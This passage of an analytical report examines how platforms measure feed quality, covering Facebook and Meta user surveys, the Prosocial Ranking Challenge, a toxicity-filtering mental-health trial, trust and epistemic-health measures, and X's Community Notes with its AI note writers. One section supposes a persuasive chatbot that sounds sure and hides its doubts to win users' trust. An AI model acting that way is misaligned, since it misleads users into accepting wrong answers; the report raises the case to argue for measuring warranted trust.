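Facebook also asked people whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with very large audiences were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict "bad for the world" answers and demoted the posts it picked out. This reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. In an internal summary obtained by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) for *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, the team described the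 results as good apart from "a decrease in sessions", and gave that drop as its reason for trying another method.

The second version of the model demoted more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, visits didn't fall, and the company approved this version. A Facebook spokesman said that no change to the News Feed was ever made solely because of its effect on time spent. That may well be true, but in its summary the team gave the drop in visits as its reason for weakening the model and mentioned no other fault.

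There is also some doubt about what this question measured. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers lined up with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a general tactic in which a company tries out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. The company can then say that users disliked a post, which is easier than saying that the company did. If a team picks a question because it gives the answers the team already wanted, the survey makes the decision look more legitimate but adds little information.

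### Surveys about the whole experience

User-level surveys are the obvious way to find out whether any of this makes people better off, and platforms do run them. Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the past seven days. Such questions sometimes detect changes that other data would miss. In one 2020 experiment, recent changes to Instagram barely changed the number of people who reported bullying but made the bullying they reported less severe.

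The results are much weaker for broader questions. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare users who had the new MSI ranking with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. When Instagram tried hiding the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 percent, but general well-being didn't change. According to an internal document, Facebook's measures of whether users thought the company cared about them were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

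Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ranking changes typically move well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting 0.01 SD takes about 157,000 in each. If Facebook's 100,000 respondents were evenly split between two groups, the survey could have reliably detected an effect of about 0.018 SD, roughly a twentieth of the drop in well-being associated with losing a job. The null result therefore indicates that the average effect on users was very small.

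However, an average can hide harm to a small group. If a ranking change lowered well-being by 0.2 SD for 5 percent of users and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.01 SD, and even this survey would probably have missed it. Some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that effects often differ between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, though others saw little of this. Someone with an eating disorder may react very differently from most people to a feed full of diet videos. It helps to ask the people most at risk narrower questions. As one platform put it, "a narrow scope works", and it is easier to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers than to raise anyone's general well-being.

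The products themselves may affect users even though changes to their ranking have had small effects. Allcott (2019) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their subjective well-being rose, they were less politically polarized, and they knew less about the news. Leaving Facebook for a month is a far bigger change than using a slightly different version of it, so it isn't surprising that this experiment found an effect and the ranking experiments didn't. The difference suggests that how much people use a product may matter more to their well-being than the order of its posts. If so, a company that rejects any survey model that reduces visits may be ruling out changes that would improve users' well-being.

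### What companies have published since 2024

At a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms present were already using item-level surveys. Several said that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention and that others did not. The group knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helped retention. Companies have since published such evidence, so the group's paper is best read as a record of practice up to 2024.

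The largest test is on Facebook Reels, the short-video feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's older rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2 percent and found 66 percent of the true matches, up from 45 percent. Meta now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match, demotes those with a low one, and uses the predictions to choose which videos to consider for ranking. It reports that the feed now shows more niche content and less that is merely popular.

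Li and colleagues at Kuaishou ask users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offer "Uncertain" as a third answer so that people don't have to guess. Their main technical problem was that when one model learns from both clicks and survey answers, the billions of clicks outweigh the few answers. They gave the survey data its own part of the network, which clicks can't overwrite, and then used pairs of satisfying and unsatisfying videos to bring the main ranking closer to people's answers. The method adapts one that AI developers use to train chatbots on human preferences.

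| Source | Survey question is about | Change in survey answers | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapil and colleagues (Pinterest) | Visual appeal | None reported | More saves and successful sessions |
| Meta (Facebook Reels) | Match with interests | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Engagement +5.2% |
| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou) | Satisfaction with the video | Satisfied +0.5% to +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% to −1.1% | Watch time about +0.5%, retention +0.04% |
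| Bakhshi and colleagues (Meta) | Intention to return | None reported | Visits per user +0.03% |

Every result in the table favored the company. The Kuaishou test lasted seven days and the test by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted fourteen, so neither was long enough to detect the kind of reversal that Facebook saw after two years without its quality terms. None of the four reported any effect on users' well-being.

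Researchers have also started to use "satisfaction" more loosely. Li and colleagues checked their survey by confirming that satisfied respondents watched and interacted more than usual, and dissatisfied ones less. This is some evidence that respondents weren't clicking at random, but agreement with engagement is an odd test for a survey meant to correct for misleading engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a follow-up to the Kuaishou method, goes further and leaves survey answers out of its "user satisfaction metrics" for live tests, which are retention, watch time, and actions such as likes and comments.

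### Retentive Relevance

Meta's other recent survey is explicitly connected to the company's business interest. Bakhshi and colleagues ask people, straight after a video, how likely they are to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". They call the answer Retentive Relevance and present it as an improvement on questions about how good the video was.

They did more validation than most companies publish. They interviewed eight people about how they understood the question, and seven could consistently tell it apart from questions about interest or time well spent. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers of answers to the "worth your time" and interest matching questions. People's average answers for a type of content correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching, so the three questions overlap but aren't the same.

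The main test was whether a survey answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. A model that already had the user's history and activity predicted this correctly 78 percent of the time.

| Model for predicting next-day return | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 76.0% |
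| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With interest matching | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The "worth your time" survey question is useless for predicting return visits, but using it cut views of political misinformation by 12 percent. A team that chose surveys by how well they predict return visits would have discarded the question before discovering this effect.

The prediction test may not even be a good guide to improving retention. Interest matching added almost nothing to the prediction, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by it improved retention. Both can be true because predicting who will return tomorrow is different from knowing which videos would cause more people to return. Someone who opens the app every day may answer "very likely" out of habit, whatever the video was. In the live test, ranking by Retentive Relevance raised visits per user by only 0.03 percent, or about one extra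 visit per 3,300, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect.

The same test had larger effects on content. Reports of bad posts fell by 1.4 percent, other negative feedback by 1.5 percent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 percent. These are probably real benefits to users, and the best evidence that asking about return visits does some good beyond the visits themselves.

It is still strange to call the question a measure of users' long-term value. A smoker's answer about how likely they are to buy another packet would predict sales very well, but it wouldn't show that smoking is good for them. Bakhshi and colleagues have retreated somewhat. In their October 2025 preprint, they claimed that the measure captured "longer term user intentions" and helped to align systems with users' "long-term interests and values". In the version published in May 2026, they kept "Long-Term User Value"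 in the title but wrote of "stated interests and values" and added that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". They also corrected two confidence intervals that had not contained their own estimates.

### Agreement or selection

Stray and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta researcher who worked on the 2024 paper, think that what users say they want and what companies want are the same more often than critics think. In Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Stray argues that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. Iyer blames the slow uptake of quality signals more on impatience than on greed, since it is hard to persuade a manager to accept worse numbers now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. If they are right, a funder could do a lot of good by paying for longer experiments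 and publishing the results, because companies would then adopt better measures out of self-interest.

The published tests since 2024 seem to support them. But a company that drops every survey that reduces visits will have only favorable results to publish. Suppose it tries 40 questions, of which 20 would improve users' lives if it ranked by them and 20 would not. If a question's effect on visits is unrelated to whether it helps users, and half of each group raise visits, the company keeps 20 questions and announces all 20 as successes for both users and the business. Ten of those do not help users, and the company has dropped ten others that would have. The outcome is worse if the most helpful questions tend to reduce visits.

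Nobody outside the companies knows how many questions they have tried and dropped, but the documented cases look like selection. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model until visits recovered and refused to risk MSI to reduce harmful reshares, and Bakhshi and colleagues validated a question by how well it predicted return visits. The deactivation experiment also counts against using retention as the judge, because the people whose well-being rose during their month away used Facebook much less afterwards, so the month would have failed a retention test.

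The surveys that survive this selection still have some value. The weaker "bad for the world" model still demoted some bad posts, and Pinterest's users presumably do prefer better pictures. But because of the selection, the surveys' commercial success can't be used as evidence that they improve people's lives. A company could supply that evidence by asking a large holdout group a well-being question over a year or two and publishing the results for both the surveys it kept and those it abandoned. Outside researchers can also supply some of it, since they have found ways to rerank people's feeds without the platforms' cooperation.

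## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The most ambitious of these outside tests is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Jonathan Stray and a team based at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in January 2024. They offered $60,000 in prizes for algorithms that would rank social media posts to reduce conflict, improve well-being or inform people better. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), up to ten finalists would receive $1,000 each, and those whose code was fast and secure enough for live feeds would share another $50,000. The team would then test up to five entries on real users. It estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per algorithm.

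The platforms had no say in the challenge, so it is a good test of what outside funding can do. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report results for three competition entries and two algorithms they chose themselves.

### How the team changed people's feeds

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension collected up to about 50 of the posts the platform had picked, sent the text to the team's server and displayed the posts in a new order. Some of the algorithms also added or removed posts. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same half-second delay and came back unchanged, so slower loading couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election and inauguration.

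Each algorithm relied on a proxy of its own. Two of them used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for qualities such as curiosity or insult. One of these two, called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, ordered posts by

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average of several Perspective scores between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a thoughtful but furious post might score 0.5 − ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.6 = 0. A milder one with less to say might score 0.4 − ½ × 0.1 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.3 and appear above it.

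Some of these proxies were weak. The team dropped Perspective's score for nuance after finding that it mostly measured comment length. Another algorithm, Diverse Approval, looked for "bridging" posts, which people on opposing political sides would both rate well. It used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict how average Republicans and Democrats would rate each post, and nobody systematically checked those predictions against real people's ratings.

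*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the trial began, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They included news knowledge, support for political violence, time spent on the platforms and affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own). The team measured well-being with five statements from the World Health Organization about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed".

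### Funders, costs and recruitment

Stray and colleagues list eight funders: the DALHAP Foundation, Google Jigsaw, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Project Liberty, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Reset.Tech, and two individuals, Dan McCormick and Justin Kosselyn. Google owns none of the three platforms, but Jigsaw helped pay for and build the two algorithms that used its tool, so it had some stake in how well they performed.

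More than 255,000 people started the screening survey. About 17,000 installed the extension, and the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week became the final sample. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or about $43 for each person in the sample and $107 for each one who answered the last survey. Over 80 percent of the money went to finding people rather than paying them for surveys. The control group was twice as large as each of the five other groups, so each of those five cost about $57,000 to recruit, close to the original quote. These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who built and maintained the extension. The team believes it had already used most of the American market research industry's capacity for a few weeks, so more money wouldn't have made recruitment much faster.

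### Less polarization and a slightly worse experience

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. Participants rated both parties' voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. On average, they rated their own side about 40 degrees higher, and this gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The 1.5-degree change is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The change in the full index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends from each party, is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

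| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
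| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |

*Significant at the 5 percent level.

The experience index measures whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 SD overall. Add News reduced polarization the most, but it also worsened people's experience the most. It was designed to improve news knowledge but didn't, and its estimated effect was slightly below zero.

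Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (roughly 7 percent) and time on Reddit by 0.20 (roughly 11 percent), while time on X rose by 0.32 (roughly 11 percent). The team doesn't know why X was different. The rise on X is the main basis for the claim in the paper's subtitle that polarization can fall "without Sacrificing Engagement". It also suggests that X's own ranking wasn't generating as much desktop use as it could have.

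Across the three sites, though, time spent fell by about 2 percent. That estimate isn't significant at the 5 percent level, but a real loss of that size would alarm a company like Kuaishou, which counted a half-percent increase in watch time as a success. The pooled figures for time are also almost identical to those for the two Perspective algorithms alone, even though Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day. They may therefore describe those two algorithms better than they describe all five.

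According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, the team planned to correct its primary results for the number of outcomes tested, since one in twenty tests will look significant by luck even when there is no effect. Stray and colleagues describe no such correction. With ten outcomes, the simplest version would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization, at about 0.02, would miss that threshold, while the worse user experience, at about 0.002, would meet it. On these data alone, there is better evidence that the algorithms worsened user experience than that they reduced polarization.

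Earlier experiments make the polarization result more believable. Stray and colleagues compare it with a 2025 study by Tiziano Piccardi and others, who used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts lower in users' X feeds for ten days. This narrowed the thermometer gap by 2.1 degrees. When Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, the gap narrowed by 0.96 degrees.

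Around the 2020 election, Meta and academic researchers tried showing Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that these experiments failed because they showed people more content from the other side without choosing content that bridges the divide. That is plausible, but nobody has tested both approaches on the same people.

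### How much the null results rule out

The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 SD, with a 95 percent interval from −0.040 to +0.034. Even the largest drop in that range is only about a tenth of the one that goes with losing a job. The result for news knowledge is much less informative, because its interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.07.

These limits apply to an experiment that changed only a small part of people's social media use. Participants had to do at least 30 percent of their browsing on a computer, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. More than half of them said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of under 9 minutes a day on the three sites, counting days without any use. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing the whole feed could have effects several times as large, good or bad.

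Pooling the five algorithms, as the team had planned, makes small effects easier to detect, but it could also hide one algorithm's benefit if another did harm. There is little sign of this for well-being, where the estimates for individual algorithms range from −0.016 to +0.013 SD. The original plan was for about 1,500 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD in most cases. Comparing each person's answers before and after made the estimates more precise than planned, but not precise enough to show which algorithm worked best.

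Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the team had hoped for up to 12,000. Treated and control participants completed the later surveys at almost the same rate, so dropout probably didn't cause the polarization result. But it made the sample less typical, since those who remained were willing to keep a research extension on their computer for months. Many of the others may have left early because they were confused about when they would be paid.

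The experiment also can't show whether the rankings would still work once people who post knew about them. Stray and colleagues expect politicians and journalists to become more constructive if constructive posts get more views, which would make the effect larger. Publishers' response to Facebook's 2018 change suggests they might game the classifiers instead.

### Hiding toxic posts and mental health

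Several members of the team used the same infrastructure for a separate experiment. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a working paper whose authors include Mateusz Stalinski, tested the effect of hiding toxic posts and comments. The extension hid anything with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33, meaning at least a third of human raters would probably call it toxic. Part of the control group saw everything, and the rest had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The Civic Health Project and Jigsaw funded the trial.

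The filter cut toxic content from 7.75 percent of what people saw to 0.05 percent. But after six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 SD relative to the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either of two standard questionnaires had risen by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the harm doesn't seem to come from missing posts in general.

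Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD, explains the harm. A rude post often comes from a friend, or from someone angry on behalf of the user's own political side, so hiding it also removes some of the user's company. In line with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. However, the loneliness figure is shaky because it comes from 171 people in the second of two waves, and the researchers added the questions only after the first wave had shown unexpected harm.

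To put a price on the symptoms, they converted the questionnaire scores into the health values used for QALYs. The average value fell by 0.0195, and the treatment lasted six weeks:

0.0195 × 6/52 = 0.00225 QALYs

That is about 20 hours of full health per person. Valuing a year of health at each participant's household income gives a cost of $158 per treated participant, with a 95 percent interval from $38 to $243. At a flat $50,000 per QALY, the cost would be $113. Neither figure includes the benefits of moderation to the people whom toxic posts attack, or any reduction in offline violence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say their result is not an argument for abandoning moderation. They suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look.

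The main estimate, which covers 664 people, about half of those who enrolled, is surprisingly large. The 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment improved well-being by only 0.09 SD, and it would be odd if hiding 8 percent of the posts people see on their computers did more harm than quitting Facebook did good. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overstate its size. The direction of the result is worth taking seriously, but someone should replicate the study before a company relies on the size of the effect.

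### Reconciling the two experiments

The pooled null result is consistent with this harm, because only one of the five algorithms in the challenge pushed toxic posts down. If that one had lowered well-being by 0.15 SD and the others had done nothing, the pooled effect would have been −0.03 SD, which is within the interval. But the separate estimate for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was +0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.056, so harm of 0.15 SD looks very unlikely for that algorithm.

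The main reason is probably that the two treatments were different. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved a friend's angry post further down the page, where the user could still find it, and put something more constructive in its place. If people suffer from losing touch with what their friends are arguing about, demoting those posts should hurt less than hiding them.

The questionnaires also differed. The challenge's covered cheerfulness and energy, while the toxicity study's covered symptoms such as poor sleep and feeling like a failure. The two overlap a good deal, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chance may explain some of it, since a true harm of about 0.05 SD would be at the edge of both intervals.

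A company that tracked only toxicity would have called the filter a near-total success. It would have needed a mental health questionnaire and a control group to learn that its users might be worse off. The challenge has a milder version of the same problem, because polarization fell but users had a worse experience. This is a good argument for funding several measures and using some of them only as checks. Neither that argument nor the researchers' data can settle how much unpleasantness a slightly friendlier view of the other party is worth.

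### Adoption so far

The team reported no adoption by Facebook, X or Reddit when it announced its results. Some of its members were building GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system for Bluesky and other apps that use the same protocol. It is meant to let people choose among prosocial feeds or create their own. This avoids the need to persuade an executive at a large platform, but the feeds will reach only people who look for them.

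## Trust, epistemic health and Community Notes

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested people's knowledge of the news as well as their well-being, but its estimate was too imprecise to show whether any algorithm had improved that knowledge. Unlike a rise in happiness, which is usually good, a rise in trust is good only if people trust the right sources. X's Community Notes programme, in which users attach corrections to misleading posts, is the clearest case of a platform running an algorithm directly on a measure of epistemic quality. X now also trains an AI system on the results.

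### Measuring trust

Social scientists usually measure trust in other people with one question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful in dealing with them. Researchers on the World Values Survey have used versions of it since 1981. More than two-thirds of Norwegians and Danes say most people can be trusted, while fewer than one in ten Brazilians and Colombians do. Part of this gap may come from how respondents understand "most people". Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel showed in 2011 that respondents in some countries, including China, mostly thought of people they knew, so a high score there didn't mean that people had much trust in strangers.

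The OECD's 2023 trust survey asked nearly 60,000 people in 30 countries to rate their trust in the national government and other institutions from 0 to 10. About 39 percent had high or moderately high trust in the government, and 44 percent had little or none. The survey also asked how people expect officials to behave in specific situations, such as when offered a bribe, which gives governments a better idea of what to fix.

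Economists prefer to measure trust by watching what people do with money. In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, one player gets $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger can return any portion of it. A player who sends $6 and gets back half of the resulting $18 ends up with $13. On average, the first player sent about half the money.

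Answers to the survey question correlate only weakly with behavior in the trust game. When Edward Glaeser and colleagues gave both to Harvard students in 2000, the answers did little to predict how much a student sent. They better predicted how much a student *returned*, which is closer to trustworthiness than trust. A later comparison across countries found a stronger correlation, so the question may work for comparing nations but not for detecting which users of an app have become more trusting. The game also measures more than trust, because people who are generous or willing to take risks send more too.

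A company could raise any of these scores by persuasion alone. If a chatbot sounds sure of itself and hides its doubts, people will probably trust it more, whether or not its answers improve. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be trust in the trustworthy, not simply more trust. Warranted trust in a chatbot means that users accept its answers when they are right and reject or check them when they are wrong. A researcher can test this by mixing in answers already known to be wrong. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80 times out of 100:

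| | Persuasive chatbot | Candid chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 95% (76 of 80) | 85% (68 of 80) |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 90% (18 of 20) | 35% (7 of 20) |
| All answers that users accept | 94% | 75% |
| Gap between right and wrong answers | 5 points | 50 points |

A developer who tuned for overall acceptance would choose the persuasive chatbot, although its users accept more than twice as many wrong answers. The gap in the last row is a much better target, though a developer could also widen it by making the chatbot's mistakes more obvious. Measuring the gap requires an answer key. Researchers can write one for drug doses, but nobody has one for how much people *ought* to trust their government, so the OECD's 39 percent could be too low or too high.

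### Measuring epistemic health

Epistemic health covers what people know, how well they judge their own knowledge, and whether they can tell good information from bad. Researchers have separate tests for each.

Knowledge quizzes are the oldest measure of epistemic health. They are easy to mark and can detect large changes, such as the drop in news knowledge among people who left Facebook for a month in 2018. But questions about the news go out of date within weeks, and someone has to decide which facts are worth knowing.

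Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone answers ten questions, says they are 90 percent sure of each answer, and gets seven right. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages the results, so lower is better:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

They would have got the same score by saying 50 percent every time. If they had said 70 percent, they would have scored 0.21. The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe, which makes it harder to game than most tests. Calibration alone is less useful, because someone who knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated by guessing on yes-or-no questions and always saying 50 percent.

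Tests of how well people spot false news mix true and false headlines. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test, for example, has ten of each. Counting only the false headlines that people reject would give full marks to someone who rejects everything, so researchers also count how many true ones people accept. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games meant to teach people to recognize misinformation, and found that players had become more suspicious of all headlines but no better at telling true from false.

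Nobody has combined these tests into an agreed index. Someone can know a great deal and still be badly overconfident, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. A community's epistemic health also depends on things that no individual test measures, such as whether errors get corrected. The largest obstacle is probably that people disagree about who should decide the correct answers on the subjects where false beliefs do most harm. A company that appointed its own judges would face accusations of bias whatever they decided.

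### How X scores a note

X avoids appointing a judge by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree. Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

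The rater effect captures how generously a person rates notes in general. The product of the two viewpoints captures predictable agreement, such as a conservative liking a note that conservatives tend to like. The note effect is the helpfulness left over after the model accounts for both, and X uses it to decide whether everyone sees the note.

The model infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. It chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X refits the model every hour to about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. In the core model, a note must have an effect of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some smaller requirements.

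In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Two notes each get 100 ratings, and 90 percent of each note's raters find it helpful.

| | Helpful ratings, left | Helpful ratings, right | Note viewpoint | Note effect | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Note B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

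For Note A, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right:

0.4 + note effect − note viewpoint = 1

0.4 + note effect + note viewpoint = 0

The solution is a note effect of 0.1 and a viewpoint of −0.5. For Note B, both sides give an average of 0.9, so the viewpoint is 0 and the note effect is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A simple vote would have treated the two notes the same.

The example leaves out the penalty, which holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that drag the score towards zero:

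note effect = average support × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of real ratings and average support is what remains of them after removing generosity and viewpoint. With average support of 0.5, Note B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. After 100 it would score 0.46.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the core model's requirements for publication except a score of at least 0.40. A third would eventually have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44 percent received no more ratings from established raters after their first day. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the 0.40 threshold no longer applies in every case.

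### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines, where medical experts have checked them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which 97 percent of these notes were entirely accurate. They run the programme at X, but outside researchers did the study. They also cite evidence that people trust notes more than generic misinformation warnings, because a note explains what is wrong with the post. That extra trust is warranted if the notes are as accurate as the study found.

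Posts also spread much less after a note corrects them. One cited study found 46 percent fewer reposts after a note appeared, and another found a 62 percent reduction in spread and roughly double the odds that the author would delete the post.

The delay before a note appears undoes much of this. ISD, a non-profit that studies online disinformation, gives a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, gives a shorter median of about 6 hours, but this covers only the wait for a verdict, which most notes never get.

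According to research that Laprevotte cites, about 80 percent of a post's engagement usually happens before a note appears. If the note cuts the remaining fifth by 46 to 62 percent, the post's total spread falls by only about 9 to 12 percent. X also never shows a note on 91 percent of the posts for which someone has proposed one. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction would be roughly 1 percent. This estimate is crude because posts that do get notes probably have larger audiences and some of the others don't need correcting. But it is consistent with a study of the programme's gradual introduction, which found only a limited drop in total engagement with misinformation.

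The share of notes that X shows has hardly changed. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. X had rated 7.9 percent helpful and 4.0 percent unhelpful, and the other 88.1 percent were still waiting for more ratings. In October 2026, *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) again found 88 percent waiting. Laprevotte's test covered 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 10.7 percent of them.

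Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. The comparison uses eight figures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. On past data, using this rule alongside X's own system would have increased the number of published notes by 39 percent. Among raters whom X had chosen at random, 85.8 percent of ratings on the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8 percent for X's published notes overall. When both systems published the same note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner, which is useful but small next to a delay of 15 hours.

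X has also considered reducing the harm from delay by notifying people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X was working on these notifications.

### Adoption by Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Community Notes has spread faster than most measures in this field. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, built on X's published algorithm. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. Platforms could copy the system at low cost because X had published its code and data and because the system relies on volunteers, who had supplied 127 million ratings by January 2025.

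The companies also had their own reasons to adopt it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Elon Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking after buying Twitter in 2022, and turned to Community Notes. Notes let a platform spend less on fact-checking and avoid blame for the verdicts. The score also doesn't interfere with ranking posts by engagement, because it determines only which notes appear under them.

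Meta has had more trouble getting notes published than X has. Laprevotte reports that Meta published only 6 percent of proposed notes, citing a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board warned that delays and the small number of published notes might prevent the programme from dealing with misinformation as Meta intended. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it is signing up contributors in 16 Latin American countries, but won't publish notes there or drop its fact-checkers until it is confident the product works.

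The US midterms in November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since Meta switched to Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, found that amateur note writers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers, and that some of their notes weren't really fact checks. A programme can therefore copy the formula without producing the same kind of correction.

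### AI systems that write for the raters

X began letting AI systems write Community Notes in September 2025. At first, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day, by Columbia Journalism Review's count. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight accounts wrote 50.3 percent of them, according to Indicator, a news site about online deception. By September six accounts were writing 55 percent, and DiResta reports that X ran all six.

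X's system, called the Community Writer, is the nearest thing yet to what the funding proposal hopes for. People's judgments of epistemic quality affect it at almost every stage:

- X trained a version of its Grok language model on what people had previously found helpful.
- The system drafts up to three notes with this model and three with ordinary Grok, and another model trained on past ratings picks the best from each.
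- A further Grok model, trained to predict whether X will end up showing a note, filters the drafts.
- If early ratings look bad, the system deletes the note.

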